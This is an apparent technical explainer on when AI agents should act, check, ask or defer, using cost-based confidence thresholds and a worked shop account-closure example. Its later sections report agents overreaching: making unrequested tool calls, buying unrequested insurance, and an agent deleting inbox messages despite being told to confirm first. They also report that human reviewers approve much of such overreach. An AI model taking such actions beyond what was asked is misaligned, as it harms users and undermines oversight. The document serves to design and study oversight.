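Let p be the confidence that an action is right and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. A check costs c, in a reviewer's time or in computing, and catches a share d of wrong actions before they run. The gate has two options:

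| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act without checking | (1 − p)L |
| Check first | c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L |

Acting without a check is at least as cheap when (1 − p)dL ≤ c, which gives the threshold

p ≥ 1 − c/(dL)

The table applies this to a check that costs $2.

| Loss from a wrong action | Threshold if the check catches every error | Threshold if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
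| $200 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| $2,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| $20,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

A less effective check lowers the threshold because there is less to gain from running it. If dL is smaller than c, the threshold is negative and the gate should never run the check.

Reversibility affects the threshold through L, the loss that remains after any recovery. Suppose a wrong deletion costs the shop $20,000 if it is permanent and $50 if staff can restore the account. With a waiting period in which customers report 90% of mistakes, L is 0.1 × $20,000 + 0.9 × $50 = $2,045, and the threshold falls from 0.9999 to 0.999.

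L is often the hardest number to estimate. In a medical diagnosis example, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) multiplies the cost of a malpractice suit (about $500,000) by the probability that an error leads to one. The result is about $1,000 per error, which implies that roughly one error in 500 leads to a suit. This figure covers only the provider's legal costs and leaves out the patient's loss, as a shop that counted only its legal costs would leave out the customer's loss.

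### What the rule assumes

The threshold is only as good as the assumptions behind it:

- **The confidence is calibrated**, at least near the threshold.
- **Average cost is what matters.** A small shop that a single $20,000 loss would ruin should check more often.
- **The check catches the same share of errors at every level of confidence.** A reviewer who reads the same outdated balance as the agent will miss the errors it causes. The share can also fall as reviewers tire, which is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many escalations can reduce safety.
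- **The only options are to act or to check.** With p = 0.97, L = $20,000 and d = 0.5, an expected loss of $300 remains after the check. The shop might do better to leave the account open.
- **The check never stops a right action.**

The last assumption is easy to relax. If the check wrongly blocks a share f of right actions and each wrong block costs G, the threshold becomes

p ≥ 1 − (c + fG)/(dL + fG)

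For the $20 loss, wrongly blocking 5% of right actions at $40 each lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.82.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied a special case in which the only harm is a failed task, so c is 0 and G equals L. Intervening then helps only if the failure rate exceeds f/(d + f). They trained a critic model to predict failure and interrupted the agent when the predicted risk was high, either by undoing its last action or by adding a warning. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but interruptions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5% on HotpotQA, and from 46.7% to at most 16.7% on GAIA.

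A pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks illustrates the calculation. Interruptions turned about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's would-be failures into successes and about 56% of its would-be successes into failures. The break-even failure rate is therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so interruptions should have helped slightly. In the full test, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. A reviewer who only approves or rejects a finished deletion call can disrupt an agent in fewer ways than a mid-task warning can, but the shop would still need to measure f.

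### Overconfidence at high thresholds

Suppose the agent's score is five points too high, so that a score of 0.90 means a true probability of 0.85. The table shows what happens when an action just reaches the threshold and the gate lets it run. The check again costs $2 and catches every error.

| Loss from a wrong action | Threshold | True probability | Expected loss without a check | Extra cost of not checking |
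|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | $3 | $1 |
| $200 | 0.99 | 0.94 | $12 | $10 |
| $2,000 | 0.999 | 0.949 | $102 | $100 |
| $20,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9499 | $1,002 | $1,000 |

The same five points of overconfidence add a thousand times as much loss in the last row as in the first. In general, the added loss is the overconfidence times dL.

Raising the threshold by five points would correct the error for the $20 action, where the gate could require a score of 0.95. For the $20,000 action, it would have to require 1.0499, which is impossible. Even a score of 1 from this agent means a true probability of only 0.95, so a $2 check is worth running at any score once the loss exceeds $40. Kaddour and colleagues found much larger gaps, of 35 points or more, in forecasts made before a run.

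If a developer cannot rule out small errors in an agent's confidence scores, a threshold of 0.9999 means always checking. Ruling out those errors takes far more test runs than most developers have. Checking every time can still be quick if the check is automatic, like opening the export and counting the records.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single cost-based threshold is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The shop could similarly set separate thresholds for refunds and deletions, based on how accurate its agent's scores have been for each.

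### The reject option

Chow (1957) studied a version of this problem for machines that read characters. The machine could name a character or reject it as unreadable, and Chow weighted errors, rejections and correct readings to find the system with the lowest risk. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and how the error rate changes with the rejection rate.

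If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs λ, Chow's rule is to accept the most likely answer when its probability is at least 1 − λ. Dividing the shop's costs by L gives λ = c/L, so Chow's threshold is the same as the one above when the check is perfect. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the rejection cost c(x) can vary with the case x, and the threshold is 1 − c(x).

Chow's rule doesn't require every probability to be accurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if λ is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The shop should therefore judge its confidence score mainly by how well it separates cases on either side of the threshold. An average calibration error over the whole scale can hide a large error at the threshold.

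### The helper's errors

A fixed rejection cost takes no account of how well the helper will handle a particular case. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, adds the helper's errors to the calculation. As Lin and colleagues explain, the system should hand over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus the fee. If e_agent and e_helper are the probabilities of error on the case, the condition is

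e_agent − e_helper > c/L

The check rule is the special case where the helper corrects a share d of the agent's errors and adds none, so e_helper = (1 − d)e_agent.

Suppose the agent is 90% confident about each of two deletions, a wrong deletion costs $200, and a clerk's decision costs $2. If the agent acts alone, errors cost an average of $20 per deletion. For an ordinary account, the clerk is wrong 1% of the time, so handing over the decision costs an average of $4 ($2 for the clerk and $2 for errors). For a business account with unusual contract terms, the same clerk is wrong 12% of the time, and the average rises to $26 ($2 for the clerk and $24 for errors). The agent should hand the first decision to this clerk and the second to someone who knows the contract, even though its confidence is the same in both cases.

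In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested this idea on images from 100 categories. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time on some categories and guessed at random on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, training that accounted for the expert's errors beat a confidence-based rule by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Otherwise, the two performed about equally well.

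Confidence alone is often a reasonable basis for deferral. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion for systems that pass difficult cases from one model to the next. But they found that other rules did much better when the later models were specialists, when the labels contained errors, or when new cases differed from the training data. A company with separate billing, legal and database teams is also deferring to specialists, so the first exception applies to it.

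The helper's error rate also depends on what the helper sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose both an expert and the information that expert receives, with a fee for each. For the account closure, a reviewer who sees only the deletion call can confirm the account number but can't tell that the exported file is empty.

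### The value of information

Both rules are applications of the value of information, a concept from decision theory. Information is worth the amount by which it improves the expected result of the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to an agent's questions:

VoI(q) = Σ_y Pr(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under that belief, and b_y is the belief after answer y to question q. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the utility lost by asking it.

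Suppose the shop's agent is 90% sure that the customer means account 4471 rather than 4417, and deleting the wrong one costs $200. Acting now has an expected loss of $20, and a clear answer would reduce it to zero, so asking the customer which account they mean is worth $20. If a wrong deletion cost only $10, asking would be worth $1 and might not justify the interruption. With five equally likely reasons for leaving, asking why the customer is leaving would provide 2.3 bits of information, compared with 0.5 bits for the account number, but the answer is worth nothing to this decision if no reason would change what the agent does.

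The threshold for checking follows from the same formula. A check reduces the expected loss from (1 − p)L to (1 − p)(1 − d)L, so the gate should run one when the reduction, (1 − p)dL, exceeds c.

Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. A fixed confidence threshold treats a 90% guess the same way in both. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best fixed threshold 11.49. Across all tasks and question penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The researchers supplied the rewards and the penalty for each question, whereas a shop has to estimate them. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two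 questions that are useful only together.

A developer can also describe in words how much a question burdens the user. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could question different simulated users. With a supervisor, it scored 64.9% on the tasks' checkpoints and gained 0.09 points per question. With an executive, whose time the prompt treated as more valuable, it scored 56% but gained 0.13 points per question. Placing a higher value on the user's time made the questions more useful on average but left more work incomplete.

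Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, derive the cost threshold for an agent that can consult a critic model. The agent should do so when

Pr(error) > c/(ργ)

where ρ is the chance that the critic corrects an error and γ is the average gain from a correction. These are the d and L of the shop's rule. Since the agent cannot observe its probability of error, Park and colleagues use the probabilities it assigns to the permitted actions. It calls the critic when these are widely spread or when the top two are nearly equal.

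On ALFWorld, Park and colleagues' system raised task success from 24.6% to 78.3% while using about as many tokens as an agent without a critic. The gain cannot be credited to the rule for calling the critic alone, because the system also retrained the agent on its successful runs. Their derivation also treats the probability the agent assigns to an action as the probability that the action is right, so a confident mistake, such as a misread account number, would not trigger the critic.

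### Equal risk, different responses

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an accurate failure probability is not enough to decide when to intervene. It describes two runs that each have an 82% chance of failing. The system should hand one to a stronger model that can rescue it, and quit the other because nobody can rescue it. A rule based only on the probability of failure would have to treat both runs the same way.

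They propose using the intervention advantage instead:

advantage of intervention i = Q_i − Q_continue

Q_i is the expected utility of everything that follows intervention i, including the downsides of the intervention itself, and Q_continue is the expected utility of letting the agent carry on. If several interventions are available, the system picks the option with the highest Q.

We can test the argument on three runs of the account closure. Just before the deletion, each has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost $1,000. A review costs $2, and stopping costs $50 because the customer has to wait.

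- **Run A:** The export may be empty. A reviewer would notice 90% of the time and could have the agent repeat it.
- **Run B:** The refund may have gone to a stranger who has already spent it. Neither a review nor a stop would bring the money back.
- **Run C:** A court may have ordered the shop to keep the records. The reviewer has no way to find out before the deletion is due.

| Run | Delete now | Review first | Stop | Best choice |
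|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $22 | $50 | Review |
| B | $200 | $202 | $250 | Delete |
| C | $200 | $202 | $50 | Stop |

The figures are expected losses. The three runs have the same risk, but each needs a different response, and recalibration cannot separate them.

The advantage of a check is (1 − p)dL − c, which is positive exactly when p is below 1 − c/(dL). If the shop estimates d separately for each run, the threshold for run A is 0.998, so the gate orders a review. In runs B and C, d is zero, so no review is worthwhile. The argument is therefore against using one fixed threshold for every run and against leaving out the option to stop, but not against setting thresholds from costs.

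Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in ALFWorld by returning to the same point in a run and trying each of three options, which were to continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. They then trained predictors on different targets, keeping the inputs and the type of model the same. Regret is the average utility lost compared with the best option for each case.

| What the predictor learned to estimate | Regret |
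|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utility of handing over and of continuing | 0.069 |

Most of the improvement came from learning about the intervention. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% and quitting was the best choice in 48%. In a separate comparison, recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

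These tests used an ideal expert, but Zhang and colleagues also ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper. A system that switched to the helper when it predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks and completed 37%. One that estimated the value of each option handed over 35% and completed 45%. Handing over every task led to 40% success.

The benefit was much smaller outside ALFWorld. Regret fell by 0.396 in the main ALFWorld comparison, but by only 0.076 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, 0.029 on GSM8K, and 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the reduction could be due to chance. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to have the model check its own answer. Even in the test with GPT-5.4, the better system's average utility was only 0.030 above that of quitting every task immediately, partly because a failure subtracted as much utility as a success added.

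The approach also needs data that ordinary logs lack, because a log records the result of only one choice. The shop would have to replay closures on a copy of its systems, with and without a review. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, running both options took about twice as much computation as letting the agent continue. But in a version with four options, doing only a quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the benefit.

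### When to check

A check can prevent the loss from an irreversible step only if it happens before the step, since a later check can only find the mistake. Lin and colleagues therefore treat deferral as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting can bring evidence about whether the agent needs help, but the agent may take an irreversible action in the meantime.

While the steps are reversible, waiting has some advantages. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents often correct their own errors within a few steps, so a problem may be gone by the time outside help takes effect. The paper also presents a method for predicting, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. However, recovery uses up time and steps.

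The benefit of waiting depends on the evidence that will arrive. Suppose a reviewer costs $10 and catches every error, a wrong deletion costs $200, and the agent is 90% confident. Deleting without review requires 95% confidence, so the gate should send the deletion to the reviewer. But suppose a free automatic test of the export will finish in a minute. A pass, which happens 90% of the time, lowers the chance of error to 2%, and a failure raises it to 82%.

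| Result of the test | Probability | Best response | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | Delete without a review | $4 |
| Fail | 0.1 | Send it to the reviewer | $10 |

Waiting for the test reduces the average cost to 0.9 × $4 + 0.1 × $10 = $4.60. If nothing happens during that minute, the confidence stays at 0.90, the gate still requires a review, and waiting has no benefit. Likewise, the 30-day delay before final deletion helps only if the customer knows about it.

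A check can also come too early. At step 2 of the account closure, a reviewer can confirm the customer's identity and request, but the export doesn't exist yet. The shop should therefore confirm both before the refund and inspect the export between steps 4 and 5. The refund needs only a modest confidence threshold if the shop can recover most of the money.

### Which confidence should gate the deletion

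The gate could compare the threshold with confidence in the deletion call, in the call and its preconditions, or in the whole plan. The table gives invented figures for all three, before and after the agent asks the customer to confirm and opens the exported file. The four separate probabilities can be multiplied because each is the probability given that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Before the checks | After the checks |
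|---|---|---|
| The customer wants the account deleted | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| The call names the right account | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| The export is complete | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| **Call and preconditions together** | **0.956** | **0.997** |
| The confirmation email will arrive | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| **Whole plan** | **0.879** | **0.917** |

Suppose a wrong deletion costs $200 and a further review costs $2, so the threshold is 0.99. A gate that uses only the probability that the call names the right account, which is 0.995, allows the deletion before anyone has opened the export. A gate that uses the probability that the whole plan succeeds holds the deletion even after both checks, because the email may not arrive. Reviewing the deletion again would not make the email more likely to arrive, and a lost email does far less damage than a lost account.

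The shop should therefore gate the deletion on the joint probability that the call is right and its preconditions are met, given everything the agent has seen. The preconditions are the facts that must be true for the deletion to do no avoidable harm. In this example, the gate would hold back the deletion at a probability of 0.956 and allow it at 0.997. Confidence in the whole plan is more useful before the refund, when the shop can still decide not to start.

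If the possible errors differ greatly in cost, one probability is too coarse. The gate can instead add up what a check would save on each and require one when

Σ q_k d_k L_k > c

where q_k is the probability of error k, d_k the share of such errors that the check catches, and L_k the loss. Suppose deleting the wrong account would cost $20,000 rather than $200. Even after both checks, a 0.001 chance of that error carries an expected loss of $20, ten times the cost of a $2 review that would catch it. The gate should then send every deletion to that review, however confident the agent is.

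## Asking, deferring and replanning when confidence is too low

When the gate holds a deletion, the agent's right response depends on the cause of the low confidence. Simply proposing the deletion again would leave that cause in place.

| Cause | Response | In the account closure |
|---|---|---|
| A tool can supply the missing fact | Look it up | Open the exported file and count the records |
| Only the user knows the missing fact | Ask for the fact | Ask which of two accounts to close |
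| The user hasn't authorized the action | Ask for permission | Ask whether to delete the data permanently |
| The facts are available but hard to judge | Hand over to a stronger model or a specialist | Have the legal team read an unusual contract |
| The plan cannot reach the goal | Replan | Find another way to export orders older than two years |
| None of these would help in time | Stop | Leave the account open and tell the customer why |

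A response that helps with one cause of low confidence may not help with another. A stronger model may read a contract better, but it can't give permission on the customer's behalf, and the customer's approval won't fix an empty export file. If a call has several problems, the agent should start with lookups, because they take none of the customer's time and may make a question unnecessary.

If the agent stops after the refund has gone out, it should record the refund before it hands back the case, so that nobody sends the money twice.

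### Choosing a question by expected information gain

When Matsnev's separate score for request uncertainty is high, the agent knows that it should ask something, but not what. One rule is to choose the question that is expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants:

expected gain of q = H(X) − Σ_y Pr(y) H(X | y)

Here X is what the user wants, H is entropy and y is a possible answer to question q.

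Suppose a customer with two accounts, 4471 and 4417, writes, "I'm done with my account for now." Account 4417 is already suspended and has no subscription, so the message has four possible readings: delete 4471, suspend 4471, cancel the subscription on 4471, or delete 4417. If they are equally likely, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Question | Possible answers | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
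|---|---|---|---|
| Which account do you mean? | 4471 (3/4), 4417 (1/4) | 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Do you want to delete, suspend or cancel? | Delete (1/2), suspend (1/4), cancel (1/4) | 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 bits | 1.50 bits |

The agent should ask the second question first. Half the time, it will need no follow-up, and otherwise it has to ask which account to delete. If it asked about the account first, it would need a follow-up three-quarters of the time.

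This rule ignores costs, so the value-of-information rule is a better guide when some mistakes are much more expensive than others.

### Handing uncertain steps to a stronger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) pairs a cheap model with an expensive one. At each step, the cheap model generates reasoning and then an action. If the action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the expensive model generates its own reasoning and action from scratch, and the agent carries out that action instead. The best measure of uncertainty was the average of −log p over the action's tokens, where p is each token's probability. A threshold on this average is equivalent to a threshold on the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

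To set the threshold, the researchers chose a budget of five handovers per task, ran the smaller model alone on 100 tasks, and picked the threshold that would have come closest to that budget. The table shows results for 400 ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and Qwen3-480B as the larger one.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Calls to the larger model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 68% | 0 | $9.22 |
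| Handovers at random steps | 76% | 1,141 | $13.84 |
| Handovers at uncertain steps | 79% | 1,140 | $15.39 |
| Larger model alone | 79% | 10,425 | $52.44 |

ReDAct matched the larger model for less than a third of the cost. But handing over steps at random achieved about 70% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from letting the larger model take some steps rather than from choosing the right ones. The remaining three points could be due to chance in this pairing, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random handovers in every combination they tested.

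The system made only about three handovers per task instead of the planned five, partly because the larger model's actions changed the rest of the run. A shop that sets a threshold this way should therefore adjust it with handovers switched on. Handovers in ALFWorld also came mostly late in a run, when the smaller model was already in trouble, so in the account closure a handover could come after the deletion.

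### Reflecting before acting

A cheaper response is to have the same model think again. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use the following procedure:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence and writes down its concerns.
2. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent makes three new attempts that must address those concerns.
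3. Each distinct action scores the total confidence of the attempts that chose it, divided by three.
4. If the best score is still below the threshold and the agent was working from a shortened history, it repeats the reflection with the full history.
5. The agent carries out the best action.

Suppose the shop's agent has low confidence in the export. In two new attempts it proposes opening the file, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and in a third it proposes the deletion, with a confidence of 0.95. Opening the file scores 0.50 and the deletion scores 0.32, so the agent opens the file.

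The agent also keeps its earlier confidences and concerns in its history. The full system raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. A baseline that sampled several lines of reasoning and took a vote achieved more than half of these gains without using confidence, reaching 69.5% and 37.1%.

Zhang and colleagues report that reflection corrected 14.3% of the basic agent's failures but also turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures appear to be shares of all tasks, because the difference between them equals the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 improved accuracy little but required much more computation, because the agent began to re-examine trivial steps.

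Confidence usually rose after reflection, often more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. In those failed runs, reflection had made the agent more confident in a bad plan. A gate should therefore require new evidence, such as the number of records in the export, before allowing a deletion, and not rely on higher confidence alone.

### Does uncertainty pick the right run, step and remedy?

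These gains don't show how much the uncertainty score contributed. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this by intervening at every step except the last in 1,864 recorded runs, then letting the agent finish each time. They tried four remedies:

- The agent reflects on its progress toward the goal.
- A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment.
- A stronger model writes the next action.
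- An advisor gives guidance based on a list of common failures.

This produced about 82,000 alternative endings for agents based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps.

Uncertainty was moderately useful for picking which runs to intervene in. A classifier that combined 14 token-based signals detected failed AppWorld runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But every remedy lowered the scores of successful runs when applied at a random step, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

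The signals that best detected failing runs differed from those that best identified the steps where intervening would help. Even the best signal for choosing a step, P(True), had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of intervening at each step. The agent's first error didn't mark the best step either. In runs that an intervention could rescue, that error usually came in the last third of the run, while intervening helped most around the middle.

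Using the uncertainty signals to choose a remedy at each step did no better than always using the advisor. A developer therefore can't expect to tell from these signals which row applies in the table of causes and responses. The shop needs direct checks instead, such as whether the customer has two accounts or whether the export is empty.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor, VoS (Value of Steering), to predict how much an intervention would change the final score. They set its threshold to limit the share of successful runs it would disturb to a target between 5% and 30%. The table compares VoS with the triggers from the two systems described above, with each allowed one intervention per run. The figures are success rates for AppWorld and ALFWorld and average scores for WebShop.

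| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Agentic UQ trigger | ReDAct trigger | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The two older triggers helped substantially only for Qwen on ALFWorld, where intervening once in every run did about as well (69.0). Stated confidence, which Agentic UQ relies on, was exactly 1.0 at 86% of Gemma's steps, so it was rarely useful for telling steps apart. The comparison covers only the rules for when to intervene, not the complete systems.

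VoS improved on no intervention in every row, but it needs a large set of replayed runs for each agent and type of task.

### Asking for a fact or for permission

An agent may need to ask for a missing fact, such as which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means, or for permission to do something, such as permanently delete a file. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates these two kinds of request in 156 short scenarios. In each one, the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

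The ten models varied widely in caution. On scenarios where most of the three human annotators would have held back, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to act 20% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 55%. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so these are only approximate error rates. Only eight scenarios had "request a fact" as the majority answer, too few to rank the models on requesting facts.

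Every model asked less often when it had to carry out tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear, because in the tool tasks the models had to work out the action themselves and nobody mentioned permission. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that an agent will ask before deleting something just because it answers questions about deletions correctly.

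Pochampally also answered 227 of the agents' questions with a plain approval to go ahead.

| What the agent had asked | Share of cases in which it then called the tool |
|---|---|
| Permission only | 97.5% |
| Permission mixed with a request for a fact | 75.0% |
| Whether to do something else instead | 65.0% |
| When to act | 33.3% |

The agent should establish which account is the right one before asking for permission to delete it. If it asks "Shall I delete the account, and is 4471 the right one?", a customer who has misread the number may say "yes", which gives permission but doesn't establish that 4471 is correct.

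Explicit rules helped a great deal, and three models scored between 97% and 100% when a written policy determined the right decision. So a rule such as "always ask before deleting an account" is worth writing down, but the gate should also enforce it, because an agent may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her inbox.

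### Calls that nobody requested

Agents are more likely to do too much when a request is vague. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models requests such as "check my balance" and counted the tool calls beyond the minimum needed. The models averaged about 0.7 extra calls per request. They made almost exactly the minimum number of calls when the request was precise, but 2.7 times the minimum when it was vague.

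Human raters judged 340 of the extra calls and considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% welcome. For vague requests, the unwanted share fell to 64%, since some users would have wanted the additional information. The study concerns unnecessary access to private data, so the rates may not apply to deletions or payments.

| Instruction to the model | Calls relative to the minimum | Share of necessary calls made |
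|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent first | 1.74 | 96% |
| Use as few tools as possible | 1.18 | 86% |
| Ask if the request is unclear | 1.09 | 74% |
| Use only the tools on an exact list | 0.96 | 95% |

Asking removed most of the excess calls, but it also lowered the share of necessary calls that were made. Part of that drop comes from the test, because nobody answered the questions and a model that asked one made no calls. The exact list worked best, but writing it requires knowing in advance which calls are necessary. The shop can write such a list for account closures.

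Requiring models to remove unsupported calls reduced excess calls, but requiring them to justify each call did not. On less precise requests, the models made 2.28 times the minimum number of calls, and 2.42 times when they first had to give a reason for each one. The ratio fell to 1.74 when they instead had to remove calls that the request didn't support. If the shop asks its agent why a deletion is necessary, it also needs a rule for when to reject the answer.

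### What people approve

A request for permission protects the customer only if the person who answers it can recognize a bad action. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

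One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had selected for review. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model selects | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
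| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts to delete the timesheet that people approved | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| All overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was about to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the simulated day, participants had said "never" to specific examples of overreach, but they later approved 24 of the 56 prompts that matched those answers.

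The study doesn't show why approval was higher with user-written rules. Participants in that group saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the approval rates are not directly comparable. All participants also knew that no real money or data was at stake, which may have made them more lenient. But even the group that reviewed every action let 40% of the overreach through, and participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

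### Approval fatigue and the case for fewer prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models its effect on safety as an inverted U. Safety first rises with the number of reviews because fewer bad actions run unreviewed, then falls as the tired reviewer starts to miss them. The curve comes from a simulation with 125 coding-agent actions and language models as the reviewers, and the paper calls for a study with real people. Yan's sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, too little to show how attention changes over a working day.

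The obvious remedy is to send people only a few well-chosen prompts. In an invented example, the shop's agent proposes 200 deletions a day, and ten of them are wrong.

| Deletions sent to the reviewer | Wrong ones among them | Share the reviewer catches | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 with the lowest confidence | 7 | 90% | 6.3 |
| All 200 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

Fewer prompts work better here, but only if the confidence score places most of the mistakes among the 40 deletions reviewed and the reviewer's attention falls sharply as volume rises. If the score ranked deletions no better than chance, those 40 would include two mistakes on average, and the reviewer would catch 1.8. If the reviewer still caught 80% of the mistakes when checking all 200 deletions, reviewing everything would catch eight.

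The group with model-selected prompts partly tests this remedy. The model chose well: it showed participants all seven overreach actions and only three of the others. Participants still blocked only 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% when they reviewed all 18 actions, a difference that could easily be chance. Better selection saved time but didn't make people better at recognizing overreach.

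The evidence therefore supports cutting prompts to save effort, but not yet to improve judgment. The shop can safely remove prompts for lookups and changes it can undo. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Removing reviews of permanent deletions is riskier, because any wrong deletion the score doesn't flag will go ahead.

### What an approval request should show

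*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Their approval is meaningful only if they can see for themselves what the agent is doing. A request such as "The agent wants to run `delete_account`. Allow?" doesn't let them see this.

| Element | Example for the account closure |
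|---|---|
| The exact action, in plain words | Permanently delete account 4471, which belongs to Ana Silva |
| What the user originally asked for | "Please close my account and send me my data" |
| What nobody can undo | The shop will have no copy of the account after the deletion |
| Evidence from outside the agent | The export contains 1,204 of 1,204 records |
| Choices other than yes | Suspend the account instead, or cancel |

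The second row lets the reviewer recognize overreach by comparing the action with the request. The fourth row should come from a separate check, because the agent's own summary would repeat the agent's mistakes. The prompts in the permission study already described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but people still approved much of the overreach. Clear wording alone is not enough, and nobody has tested whether adding the other elements would reduce these approvals.

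The shop should not display the agent's confidence prominently. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the reflection method, warn that users may treat high stated confidence as a guarantee. If the shop does show a number, it should be a success rate measured on past closures.

An approval should also cover only the call the reviewer saw. If the account number changes, or new orders arrive after the export, the gate should discard the approval and require a new one.

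## Error guarantees and tests for a gate

A threshold based on the consequences of errors works only if the confidence scores near it are accurate, and agents' scores often are not. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does not require accurate scores. It compares scores with the right answers in past cases, then sets a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate.

### Acting on one option, asking about several

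Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model chooses one option by letter. Its probability for each letter is that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
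4. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person.

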